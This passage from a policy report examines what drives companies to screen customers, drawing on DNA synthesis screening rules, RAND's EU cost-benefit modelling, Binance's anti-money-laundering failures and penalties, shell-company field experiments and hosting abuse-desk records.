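The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Agencies are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no means of enforcing this. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen them all, but NTI reads the policy as not requiring this, so the invented company could save its $154,000.

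Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get dangerous DNA. He also points out that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines or accept them as trade-ins. Gronvall also notes that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering synthetic DNA.

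The policy may not last, either. A future administration can revise it, as the 2025 order did with the previous framework, and the text calls for a review at least every four years. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts whether the agency will get enough money for the work it has to do in a short time.

### How suppliers have responded

Several suppliers published attestations under the 2024 framework. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* made the commercial reason plain. It opened by noting that recipients of federal research funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, then stated that the company did. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* encouraged customers to learn the requirements and warned them that the rules for short strands would become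 stricter in October 2026.

Attestations are weak evidence that the condition changed what companies do. Blue Heron, now part of Eurofins, attests to its compliance in *Sequence Screening* (Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron), but it had been checking orders since the early 2000s. A company that already screened, or one that screened badly, could attest with almost no effort.

The German provider's purchase of a premium screening tool for customers who wanted American grants is better evidence, because the provider spent money to meet the condition. This is only one company, but it shows that a condition on American money can change what a foreign supplier does. Hopkins argues that access to the US market may spread screening around the world through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. RAND's interviewees said that many providers already had screening systems or supported a requirement to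 screen. RAND notes that international suppliers may run one screening process for all their customers. If most do, most of those suppliers will screen private customers too, even where the condition doesn't require it.

The effect on the rest of the industry looks small so far. The framework gave companies a reason to advertise their screening, but the IBBIS map, published two years later, shows visible screening at fewer than 10% of known providers. Many of the others may sell little or nothing to American grant holders.

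### What each route might be worth

RAND compared three ways for the European Union to expand screening. Under the voluntary route, the European Commission would recommend a code of conduct, as it did for nanotechnology research in 2008. Under the conditional route, researchers with EU grants would have to buy from suppliers that screen, and could lose payments if they didn't. Under the mandatory route, the law would bind suppliers and researchers throughout the EU, including researchers who order from abroad.

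RAND's summary gives net benefits of €193 million, €1.1 billion and €4.6 billion a year over ten years. But in its tables, these are the figures for 2036, the last year, when the market is largest, and the averages are lower.

| Route | Average yearly cost | Average yearly benefit | Average net benefit | Net benefit in 2036 | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | €190 million | 1% |
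| Conditional | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | €1.1 billion | 6% |
| Mandatory | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | €4.6 billion | 35% |

The conditional route's slightly higher return per euro is a poor reason not to move to the mandatory one. Moving would cost another €520 million a year and bring another €3.2 billion in benefits, or about €6 for each extra euro spent.

The model has more than 200 uncertain inputs. It draws a value for each, calculates the expected costs and benefits, and repeats this 1,000 times. Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. The model calculates this benefit by multiplying the chance that such a pandemic starts with a DNA order in the EU, the chance that the policy stops it, and the harm it would do.

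Based on a survey in which experts put the yearly chance of a pandemic-scale event at 1.5%, RAND assumes a chance of about 1% in 2027, rising as the DNA market grows. It assumes each event would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. With harm that large, a policy can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. If each pandemic cost €20 trillion and nothing else counted, cutting the annual chance of one by about 0.02 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.98%, would be worth €4.1 billion a year.

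RAND models two kinds of attacker. Naive attackers know nothing about screening, so wider coverage directly lowers their chance of success. Strategic attackers know how to avoid it by splitting orders, finding a careless supplier or importing DNA. They can also make several attempts before they run out of safe ones. Even under the mandatory route, 65% of attacks succeed, mostly with DNA from foreign suppliers. The conditional route does much worse because large parts of the market remain unscreened.

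About half the risk in the model comes from accidents. Half of that accident risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, and screening would not affect it. RAND assumes that screening would stop almost all accidents at other laboratories. This assumption matters most for the conditional route, where preventing accidents accounts for 60% of the benefit, compared with 44% under the mandatory route. The share is higher under the conditional route because researchers with grants are unlikely to be attackers but can still make mistakes.

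RAND's assumption about how many accidents mandatory screening would stop is generous, because suppliers normally fill an order once a researcher gives a good reason for it, even if the laboratory has no special approval. But even if screening stopped only half as many, its average benefit would still be about €3.2 billion, far more than its cost.

Screening itself would cost €270 million a year, less than half the total cost of the mandatory route. RAND attributes another €310 million to research that scientists would abandon, change or move abroad. It expects EU orders to fall by 0.6% and values each lost order at €1,000. The requirement would raise the full cost of ordering DNA by about 20%. DNA usually makes up less than 1% of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2%.

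RAND also calculated how far individual assumptions would have to change before the costs of mandatory screening exceeded its benefits in 2036. Any one of four changes would be enough: a yearly chance of a pandemic-scale event below 0.06%, harm from the prevented events below €1 trillion, compliance by fewer than 20% of those bound by the law, or more than 11% of research stopping or leaving the EU. About 7% of the simulations showed a net loss, mostly those with a low chance of a pandemic. The case for screening therefore depends heavily on experts' estimates of that chance, which nobody can measure directly.

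Sentinel Bio, one of the study's funders, campaigns for wider screening. RAND adapted CLTR's model, so the European results do not independently confirm CLTR's British cost–benefit analysis.

The results also don't apply directly to the United States. Suppliers could attest to their own compliance under RAND's conditional route, as they could under the 2024 US framework. A condition with verified screeners, regular tests and severe penalties might stop more than 6% of attacks, although it still wouldn't cover private customers.

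### From a condition to a law

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House of Representatives, could extend screening requirements to American customers who don't have federal funding. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. The combined law would cover all sales by providers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, including sales to foreign customers, regardless of who pays for the DNA. The Department of Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including against sequences designed with AI.

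Such a law would give suppliers that sell only to private customers a reason to screen, because they would risk a penalty whoever their customers are. The current policy doesn't give them that reason, since its purchasing condition applies only to customers they don't have.

The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening in the EU Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. RAND suggests modelling the system on EU rules for chemicals that people can use to make explosives. Suppliers would check customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to a national contact point, while national authorities would inspect suppliers and impose penalties. RAND estimates that the benefits to the EU would rise by about half if suppliers applied the same checks to customers outside the EU. It presents this as a plausible scenario, not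 a forecast, because some firms might move abroad instead.

Support for a law also comes from outside the DNA industry. The heads of major AI companies were among those who signed the June 2026 open letter to Congress that GEN reprinted. AI companies have an interest in such a law because if a model helps someone design a dangerous sequence, a check at the DNA company may still stop that person from obtaining it. This doesn't make the letter wrong, but DNA companies and their customers would pay most of the law's costs.

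### The worry about regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Hopkins counts it among the main difficulties for US policy on DNA screening. Large DNA companies support a law, and they could gain if it were needlessly expensive to follow. For example, a fixed certification cost of $50,000 a year would use up the entire profit of a small company that made $50 on each of 1,000 orders a year. That company might close even if its checks were excellent, and its customers would probably go to larger competitors. Companies that sell screening software would gain from standards that only their products could meet.

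Companies could also use their influence to weaken the rules. For example, a law based on the automated standard that Geneart and DNA2.0 proposed in 2009 would have protected companies that screened carelessly.

Supporters of a law can reply that it is meant to raise costs for companies that don't check their customers, because those companies now impose risk on everyone else. On that view, industry support is a problem only if the rules cost small companies more than safety requires. Hopkins recommends a competitive market in screening services, along with following international standards and using NIST's tests of what a screening system can detect. A small company could then use a cheap or free tool that passed the same test as the expensive ones.

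The November 2026 policy already partly takes this approach. NIST sets the standards and maintains the list of dangerous sequences, and suppliers can meet the requirements jointly with a screening service. But this protects small companies only if NIST has the staff to verify enough screening services before October 2027. If it verified only two or three paid services, they could charge high prices, and small suppliers would have to pay or give up their federally funded customers.

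## What made crypto exchanges identify their customers?

DNA companies that screen want a law that makes their competitors screen too. The record of crypto exchanges suggests that such a law achieves little until someone enforces it. US law has required exchanges to identify their customers since at least 2013. Binance opened in 2017 and soon became one of the largest exchanges, but it let people trade with only an email address until August 2021. It made its most important changes only after governments started investigating it.

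### What the law requires

The US Bank Secrecy Act covers "money transmitters", companies that accept money or a substitute for it from one person and pass it on to another. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, explained in 2013 that this includes businesses that exchange digital currencies. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), which settled its case against Binance, lists these businesses' duties. An exchange must have a written anti-money-laundering programme within 90 days of opening, with identity checks, a person in charge, staff training and independent reviews. It must register with FinCEN within 180 days of opening, and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, generally within 30 days of detecting them. A foreign company has the same duties if it does a substantial part of its business in the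 United States.

Most other countries follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that can blacklist countries with weak rules or enforcement. FATF extended its standards to crypto exchanges in 2018 and 2019.

Early exchanges could avoid these rules for several reasons. An exchange that takes dollars needs a bank, and banks usually want to know how it checks its customers. Binance at first only swapped one digital currency for another, so it had less need of a bank. A company could also make it unclear which government was responsible for it. The founders of BitMEX, an exchange for betting on the prices of digital currencies, incorporated it in the Seychelles. As late as November 2021, when a reporter asked about Binance's global headquarters, its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, replied that it had set up holding companies and would announce the structure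 later (Ossinger, 2021, *Binance's CEO doesn't see any way that users in China can continue*). Some customers also wanted anonymity, so an exchange that asked for a passport risked losing them to one that didn't.

### What Binance's managers knew

Binance customers who had given only an email address could withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. FinCEN describes years of warnings about these accounts. Binance admitted the facts set out in its plea agreement with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied the rest of what FinCEN describes.

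In July 2017, the month Binance opened, FinCEN penalised BTC-e, a Russian exchange that also let customers trade without identification. A contractor later briefed Binance's chief compliance officer on the similarities between the two companies' practices. In August 2018, a contractor warned him that hackers who had stolen more than $130 million seemed to be cashing out through Binance in amounts just below the two-bitcoin limit. In March 2019, a contractor told Binance that the company could not check customers against sanctions lists without at least knowing their names.

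Criminals could avoid the checks by staying within the limit. BestMixer, a service that disguised where bitcoin had come from, opened many accounts and moved more than $40 million through them, including thousands of transactions of 1.9 to 2 bitcoin. When thieves moved the proceeds of another hack in the same way, a senior manager called it "a type of standard money laundering" and advised against closing the accounts.

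Binance filed no suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in six years. Its compliance officer told colleagues that senior managers' policy was never to file one. In July 2020, after a contractor flagged accounts associated with ISIS and Hamas, the officer told staff to check whether one customer was a VIP and, if so, to close the account but let the customer take his money.

### What the missing checks were worth

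Weak identity checks helped Binance grow. It could sign up ordinary customers quickly because they needed only an email address to open an account. Those customers made the exchange busier, which attracted other traders because they could more easily find someone to trade with at a good price. FinCEN concluded that the weak checks helped Binance become the largest exchange. By Binance's own calculation, it had four times as many US customers without identity checks as with them.

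The second gain came from a few large trading firms. Throughout 2019, Binance's VIP customers produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue. US customers at times paid 15% to 20% of all its transaction fees, and in October 2020 one US firm accounted for 12% of the exchange's total volume.

These firms could easily have proved who they were, but honest paperwork would have shown that they were American, and Binance had told US authorities that it did not serve Americans. In 2019, its managers began concealing its US customers, starting with the 22 most active VIPs. Staff asked those who had already submitted American documents to submit new ones from an offshore company, and encouraged others to disguise their location with software. "On the surface we cannot be seen to have US users," the compliance officer wrote in February 2020. Later that year, a senior manager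 had US customers relabelled as "unknown" in internal reports.

Zhao thought obeying the law would have limited Binance's growth. In a September 2019 chat, he wrote that if Binance had blocked US customers from the start, it would not have been as big and would have had no US revenue for two years. He concluded that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission." The chat appears in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty*.

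In October 2020, US authorities charged BitMEX, another crypto exchange, with running an unregistered trading platform and breaking anti-money-laundering rules. That month, a Binance employee asked the compliance officer to exempt a large US trading firm from showing its owner's passport. The officer replied that the BitMEX case had made management more cautious about links to the US, and asked whether the business team still wanted to go ahead. He approved the exemption the same day.

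### How the penalties compared with the fees

In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023) divides this into a $1.8 billion fine and a $2.5 billion forfeiture. The forfeiture consisted of $1.6 billion in fees from US customers and $0.9 billion for the value of trades Binance caused between Americans and people living in Iran, in breach of US sanctions. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned and agreed to a $50 million fine. He served four months in prison in 2024.

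Two other large exchanges pleaded guilty in early 2025 to operating without the required US registration. KuCoin agreed to pay about $297 million and OKX about $505 million. For each exchange, most of the sum was forfeited fees it had collected from US customers.

If a company collects fees until the authorities catch it and then pays a penalty, breaking the law is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is lower than the fees divided by the penalty. The last column of the table gives that break-even chance, treating all the fees as profit.

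| Exchange | Fees from US customers | Total payment | Payment divided by fees | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance (2023) | $1.61 billion | $4.32 billion | 2.7 | 37% |
| KuCoin (2025) | $184 million | $297 million | 1.6 | 62% |
| OKX (2025) | $420 million | $505 million | 1.2 | 83% |

These percentages are too high because they leave out what an exchange spends on staff and computers. If only half of Binance's US fees were profit, its break-even chance would be 19%. But the fees also leave out what Binance gained elsewhere. US trading firms made the exchange more attractive to customers everywhere, and by 2023 it handled about five times the daily volume of its nearest competitor, a lead it kept after giving up the US fees.

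When Zhao wrote about forgiveness in 2019, he had little reason to expect a multibillion-dollar penalty. BitMEX had earned more than $1 billion in fees by the time US authorities charged it, and in 2021 it settled with two agencies for $100 million. A 2018 presentation to Binance's managers suggested creating a separate US company that would "accept nominal fines in exchange for enforcement forbearance." Managers rejected the plan in writing, but FinCEN found that they later carried out much of it.

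The penalties for the most basic failures were small. In 2023, FinCEN could fine an exchange up to $9,966 for each day it was unregistered and $67,544 for each day it lacked an effective programme against money laundering. Over the whole period of Binance's violations, these maximums total about $163 million, a tenth of its US fees. Binance's failure to report suspicious transactions exposed it to far larger penalties, because each unreported transaction was a separate violation with a maximum penalty of at least $67,544. FinCEN identified well over 100,000 of them, enough for a penalty of more than $6.7 billion. It settled on $3.4 billion, most of which Binance could cover with its payments to other agencies.

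The law had always made P, the expected penalty in the company's inequality, greater than zero, but for years both the likely fine and the chance of being caught looked small.

### Who left when the checks arrived

ForkLog reports that financial regulators in countries including Japan, Italy, the Netherlands and Singapore issued warnings about Binance in 2021. That August, Binance made identity checks mandatory for new customers. Three months later, its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, told Ossinger that 96% or 97% of users went through the checks and "we only lose 3% of the users."

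That figure is weak evidence of how much business exchanges lose by checking customers. Zhao was trying to win over regulators at the time, and he did not say whether he was counting every account or only active ones. He also gave the figure before Binance had dealt with its existing unchecked accounts, which FinCEN says it did not do until May 2022.

In 2022, the news site CoinDesk wrongly reported a much larger loss, saying that Binance had lost 90% of its customers because of identity checks. Forkast's *Binance spent over US$1B on compliance, founder Changpeng Zhao says* reports that Zhao called this a misquote. According to Binance, the figure referred to the users of one organisation it had removed from its platform, who made up less than 0.001% of its daily trading volume. CoinDesk changed its article to say that removing sanctioned accounts had cost Binance billions in revenue, which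 Zhao also disputed.

Trading volumes are better evidence because they don't depend on an executive's memory. Binance handled more than $9.5 trillion of ordinary trades in 2021, about half the total for exchanges run by companies. In 2022 it handled more than $5.2 trillion, about 60% of the total. Its volume fell by about 45%, while the total fell by more than half. If checks had driven away customers who mattered to its revenue, Binance should have lost market share, but it gained share instead.

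Binance also stopped charging fees on many bitcoin trades in July 2022, and FTX, a major competitor, collapsed that November, so Binance might have grown even more without the checks. But the volumes fit FinCEN's finding that Binance's revenue came mostly from large firms, and an exchange that relies on large firms can lose many small anonymous customers without losing much trade.

Some customers could avoid identity checks without leaving Binance, because it let brokers open accounts for clients without identifying them to Binance. One US-based trading firm had already changed its registration three times to avoid regulation. When Binance tightened its checks, the firm became a client of a broker, which said the firm would not have to go through Binance's identity checks. In November 2022, Binance still dealt with about 100 such brokers. FinCEN looked closely at roughly half of them and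 found 22 that appeared to put no restrictions on US customers. Another broker, in Russia, asked its users only for an email address.

Some customers moved to a different exchange. After US authorities acted against BTC-e in 2017, Binance reportedly became one of the large recipients of ransomware payments. Customers could similarly weaken DNA screening by moving to providers that don't screen.

ShapeShift, a smaller exchange, let people swap coins without opening an account until 2018, when it began to require identification. In January 2021, it was able to drop the requirement by sending customers' trades through decentralised exchanges, which are programs that let people trade directly from their own digital wallets. These programs give anonymous traders an alternative that no single company can remove by checking its customers, much as open-weight models do in AI.

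Research on banks also suggests that criminals seek out lax companies. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) used the growth of shale gas as a natural experiment. Banks that benefited more from the boom filed fewer suspicious-activity reports about customers in other, unrelated states than banks that benefited less. A likely reason is that a bank with plenty of new deposits can turn away doubtful customers, while one that needs deposits accepts them and then has more to report. Gao and colleagues conclude that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other.

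### What exchanges gained by complying

Zhao predicted to Ossinger that checks would bring Binance more customers because most people "feel more comfortable using a licensed exchange." Business partners were already asking about checks. In 2019, a state regulator wanted to know how one of Binance's partners could be sure that Binance blocked Americans, and Binance gave a misleading answer. In April 2020, a company that Binance hoped to work with tested Binance by trying to open accounts with an Iranian internet address and postal address. The company was able to open them and raised the problem with Binance.

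Coinbase, Binance's best-known American competitor, shows what a company can gain by accepting regulation. It sought US licences early, listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2021, and became the custodian for most of the bitcoin funds that US regulators approved in January 2024. The large asset managers that run those funds could hardly have left their clients' bitcoin with an unlicensed exchange. Their business gave Coinbase a reason to check its customers' identities regardless of how likely it was to be fined, just as buyers who insist on screening give providers a reason to screen in the DNA example.

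Coinbase had a licence, but its checks were poor. By late 2021, it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about customers' transactions. In January 2023, it reached a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator, half of it a penalty and half to be spent on compliance. Another American exchange, Bittrex, had two employees reviewing transactions by hand for most of the period that regulators investigated, according to King & Spalding's *AML Enforcement in 2023* (2024). Following up alerts takes most of the labour in crypto screening, as it does in DNA screening, and an exchange's partners and customers would find it hard to tell whether anyone was doing it.

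These gains were also not enough to put the compliant exchanges ahead. Binance outgrew Coinbase while avoiding the checks, and FinCEN said Binance had gained an unfair advantage over companies that were paying for them.

### The American retreat of 2025

The US government became much more lenient towards crypto companies in 2025. In March, President Trump pardoned BitMEX's founders and the company itself, which a court had fined $100 million in January. In April, the Justice Department disbanded its crypto enforcement team and told prosecutors not to pursue exchanges for what their customers did, or for breaking regulations unknowingly. Trump pardoned Zhao in October.

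The pardons reduced the personal penalties executives could expect, including prison, which is one of the few penalties a company cannot take on for them. But the Bank Secrecy Act remained in force, and Zhao's pardon did not cover Binance, which had agreed to outside monitors for three years under its plea and five years under its settlement with FinCEN. A July 2025 law also extended the Act to companies that issue dollar-backed digital currencies.

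Binance did not return to email-only accounts after the pardon. It had already paid to set up identity checks, and ending them would have risked its business in other countries. In the European Union, the last transitional period for unlicensed exchanges ended on 1 July 2026, so an exchange now needs a licence to serve customers there. A government that stops enforcing its law may therefore have little effect on a global company that still needs other governments' permission to operate.

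It is less clear how well Binance used its checks. In November 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that about $400 million had reached Binance accounts over the previous year from Huione, a Cambodian financial group that FinCEN had accused of laundering money for criminals. An exchange can't stop someone from sending coins to its addresses, so the deposits alone do not prove that Binance's checks failed. But an exchange can freeze coins once they arrive, and Binance was already supposed to know who owned the accounts.

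### Thousands of emails to company-formation agents

The history of exchanges can't show exactly what made them change, because new laws, investigations, partners' demands and a growing market all came at about the same time. The best causal evidence on customer checks comes from an experiment in a related industry, corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. Some of these are shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts. Criminals use anonymous shell companies to hide money, so international standards require providers to identify the people behind each company.

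For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients who wanted a company but preferred not to identify themselves. They used 21 invented identities and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries (Sharman, *Global Shell Games*, Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014). They assigned the emails at random so that any consistent difference in the replies would come from the emails' content.

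A basic version of the email gave no particular cause for suspicion. Each of the other versions changed one thing. Some mentioned the international rules on identifying clients, and some also mentioned penalties for breaking them. Some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. In others, the client looked risky, for example because he came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement, or because he seemed to have links to terrorism.

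Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. A client who kept emailing providers would therefore have needed fewer than five replies, on average, to find one that asked for no identification. This is an example of the weakest-link problem, because clients could email another provider for free.

| What the email added | What happened |
|---|---|
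| A mention of international rules | No significant change overall |
| A mention of penalties | Providers were no more likely to comply |
| An offer to pay extra | Fewer providers complied |
| A client with a high risk of corruption | Fewer providers replied, and fewer complied |

Money had the effect an economist would expect. The result for corruption is more surprising, because providers should ask risky clients for more identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) call it alarming in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*. Part of the explanation may be that careful providers ignored suspicious emails. Ignoring an email protects the provider, but it doesn't warn the police, and the client can try the next provider on the list.

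Where a provider was based also mattered. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Unexpectedly, firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Firms in tax havens complied the most, and mentioning international law did make a difference to them.

A reminder of the law worked only in tax havens. This may be because they had spent years under threat of international blacklists, while rich countries had written much of the law but had not always applied it to their own providers. Providers have reason to take a mention of the law seriously if they already expect inspections, but it gives no new information to a provider that has never been inspected. Binance's compliance officer also knew the law, but his managers became more cautious only after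 a case against a competitor, and then only briefly.

The email experiment may overstate how often providers fail to identify customers, because a provider that seems lax in its first reply may still ask for a passport before it sets up the company. The mention of penalties also came from a supposed client who had no power to impose them, so the experiment tested the effect of reminding providers of a penalty but not the effect of enforcing one.

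### The same question for banks

Banks face much heavier enforcement than company-formation agents, with fines that have reached billions of dollars. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and used them to request corporate accounts from internationally connected banks around the world. Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. International rules set out a "risk-based approach", under which banks should examine the riskier companies more closely and turn some away.

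Findley, Nielson and Sharman's early draft (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, covers 12,000 banks and other financial firms and twelve shell companies. The researchers also varied how much business the customer promised, from $500,000 to $30 million. Neither risk nor reward made much difference to whether a bank was willing to offer an account. Scholars asked to predict the results had expected banks to respond to risk. In the published version, Findley and colleagues report that banks did respond slightly to risks linked to a customer's country, but not to the prospect of more revenue.

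This differs from the first experiment, in which offering more money made providers less careful. The offers differed, since the client in the first experiment openly proposed to pay for confidentiality and the client in this one only described a larger business. The people reading the emails probably differed too. The owner of a small company-formation firm may answer the email and keep the fee, while the junior employee who answers at a bank gains little from a large new account.

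The draft's explanation is that bank employees follow scripts that tell them what to ask any customer who writes in. A script makes employees harder to tempt but worse at noticing dangerous customers. When Britain's financial regulator examined banks in 2011, over half had failed to do the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and some explained this by saying that a customer was "very nice" or came from a respectable family.

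Crypto exchanges can automate identity checks more easily than judgments about risk. An exchange can program its website to refuse any trade until the customer has uploaded a passport, and a regulator can test that by trying to open an account. Regulators have a much harder time testing whether staff would recognise a money launderer whose passport is genuine.

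## How do hosting, cloud and domain companies decide how much abuse to stop?

Most hosting and domain companies ask new customers for much less information than a crypto exchange does, so how much misuse they stop depends largely on how their abuse desks handle complaints.

### From complaint to suspension

Suppose a bank finds a copy of its login page on a rented server. Criminals use such pages for phishing, tricking people into handing over passwords or card numbers. The bank looks up which company controls the server's internet address and emails that company's abuse desk a link, a screenshot and the time it saw the page. An employee there opens the page to confirm the complaint, finds the customer's account, and tries to judge whether the customer is a criminal or another victim.

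If hackers have broken into a bakery's website and hidden a fraudulent page there, the host should warn the bakery and get the page removed, because closing the account would take an honest business offline. If the customer rented the server for the fraud, the host can suspend the account at once. The company that sold the domain name can only switch off the whole name, not a single page. If the customer is a reseller that rents the server to someone else, the host warns the reseller and waits for it to deal with its own customer.

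### Who bears the cost

Victims of a phishing page usually have no relationship with the company hosting it, but the person running the page is a paying customer. Checking complaints also takes staff time. A review as long as the manual customer checks in the DNA study would cost $14.04, more than half the monthly rent of a $25 server. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that relies on voluntary action by both the people who collect evidence and the companies that receive it.

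Some of the harm from abuse falls on the host. Organisations such as Spamhaus publish blocklists of internet addresses that send spam or control malicious software, and email services around the world refuse messages from those addresses. If the host does nothing, Spamhaus can extend the listing to neighbouring addresses, which honest customers use. The larger networks that carry a host's traffic can also threaten to disconnect it.

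The law adds pressure mainly after someone complains. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal material only if they act promptly once they know about it. Under US copyright law, a host that promptly removes material after a valid notice similarly avoids paying damages for its customer's copying. For most other civil claims over what customers publish, US law protects hosts even if they ignore complaints. Hosts have little reason to look for abuse when their protection depends on not knowing about it, although under EU law they don't lose that protection merely by searching voluntarily.

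### What one host did with 1.3 million reports

Outsiders can rarely see how an abuse desk makes decisions. In September 2020, Dutch investigators raided a hosting company long reputed to shelter criminals and copied its records. In *Tickets to Hide*, Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) used these records to follow 1.3 million abuse reports from 2011 to 2020, matching them by internet address and date to warnings the company sent its customers. The reports averaged about 390 a day, and fewer than five people at the company communicated with customers.

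Only 2.6% of reports led to a warning. The table compares the company's record with the priorities recommended by M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic until the target stops working.

| Type of abuse | Recommended priority | Reports | Share that led to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and other harmful material | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% |
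| Botnet control and denial-of-service attacks | High | 9,480 | 11.1% |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% |
| Scanning for weak computers, and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% |
| Copyright and trademarks | Depends on the country | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |

Although the industry guidance ranks spam below malware and phishing, the company passed on spam reports more than twice as often, mainly because of Spamhaus. In 2011, the company told a customer that Spamhaus had "listed your IPs, and we didn't care". Spamhaus then listed larger blocks of addresses and finally the whole network, so thousands of other people could not send email. Over the whole period, 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports and 84% of its botnet reports led to warnings. Level 3, a network that exchanged traffic with the company and could have cut it off, also got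 the company to act.

The company mostly did not act on complaints from copyright owners. NetResult, which sent takedown demands on behalf of rights holders, filed 126,085 reports, which led to four warnings. When a customer asked in 2016 about the DMCA, the main American law on online copyright, the company replied, "DMCA is USA law. We are not in the USA." It did act on complaints from lawyers and from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, which it thought could cause it trouble.

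The company warned customers about 66% of reports of child sexual abuse material in 2019 and 85% in 2020, when the Dutch government was pressing hosting companies to act. But Bijmans and colleagues found no case where it dropped a customer over such material. The only four terminations they found in nine years were over denial-of-service attacks, which overload the host's own network.

Good evidence also made the company more likely to act. It issued warnings for 72% of the phishing reports from Netcraft, which checks its reports carefully before sending them and then monitors the page. It rarely acted on the tens of thousands of messages from Fail2Ban, a program that can automatically send a complaint after a few failed logins, but an honest abuse desk might also give those the lowest priority.

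These records come from one disreputable company, and Bijmans and colleagues do not claim that the rates apply to other hosts. A warning to a customer also does not guarantee that the abuse stops. But because the company had little interest in stopping abuse, its records make it easier to see which pressures work without goodwill. It acted when the business it stood to lose (W in the earlier inequality) was large and the loss was likely.

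### Do better reports get more done?

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, ran an experiment on websites that spread malicious software, which members of the public had reported to the non-profit StopBadware in late 2011. They sent detailed reports about some sites, brief reports about others, and none about the rest. After 16 days, 62% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 45% of those without a report. Brief reports worked about as well as no report.

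Another experiment tested whether the sender's reputation matters. In the winter of 2014–15, researchers sent hosting companies and site owners 480 reports about websites infected with Asprox malware. The reports came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. They significantly increased clean-up compared with unreported sites, but the researchers found no evidence that more reputable senders got better results.

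This seems to conflict with the Dutch records, where the sender mattered a great deal. The likely explanation is that none of the three senders in the experiment could hurt a host that ignored them, whereas Spamhaus could block email from a host's customers. A respected name may therefore add little to a detailed report unless the sender can also penalize the host. The infected sites also mostly belonged to hacking victims, who had their own reasons to clean up, unlike a spammer who is paying for a server.

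Contacting the site's owner directly can also help. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016) studied 760,935 website hijackings detected by Google. Sites whose owners were contacted directly were over 50% more likely to be cleaned up, and their infections were at least 62% shorter. However, Google could not contact every owner, and those it could reach may have been more attentive anyway.

Information about past abuse does less to change a host's habits. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) studied more than 28,000 web addresses that StopBadware had shared in bulk with hosting companies. Sharing the addresses helped get them cleaned up, but the study found only limited evidence that it improved the companies' later responses to malware. Some companies improved and others got worse. They had all asked for the data, so even hosts with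 some interest in the problem did not reliably change.

### Publishing who sends the most spam

A company may care more about its security record if customers and competitors can see it. *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 7,919 American organisations. The researchers compared the spam leaving each organisation's network with that of others in its industry, then randomly assigned organisations to receive no report, a private report, or a report also posted on a public website.

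Reports combined with publicity significantly reduced spam from organisations that had been sending a lot of it. In an earlier trial of 1,718 networks in eight countries, which was not fully randomised, publishing rankings reduced outgoing spam by about 16%. Organisations were less likely to improve when the worst spammer in the ranking sent more spam, perhaps because they looked good by comparison.

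Andrew Whinston, one of the researchers behind the American experiment, wants the federal government to set up an independent body to publish such ratings, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*. Ratings would probably do less to reduce abuse at hosts that profit from it. Most organisations in the experiment were not selling services to spammers, and the spam from their networks often came from hijacked computers. A host that rents servers to criminals might gain customers from a bad rating, just as a public list of DNA companies that screen can help attackers find those that don't.

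### What tolerating abuse earned

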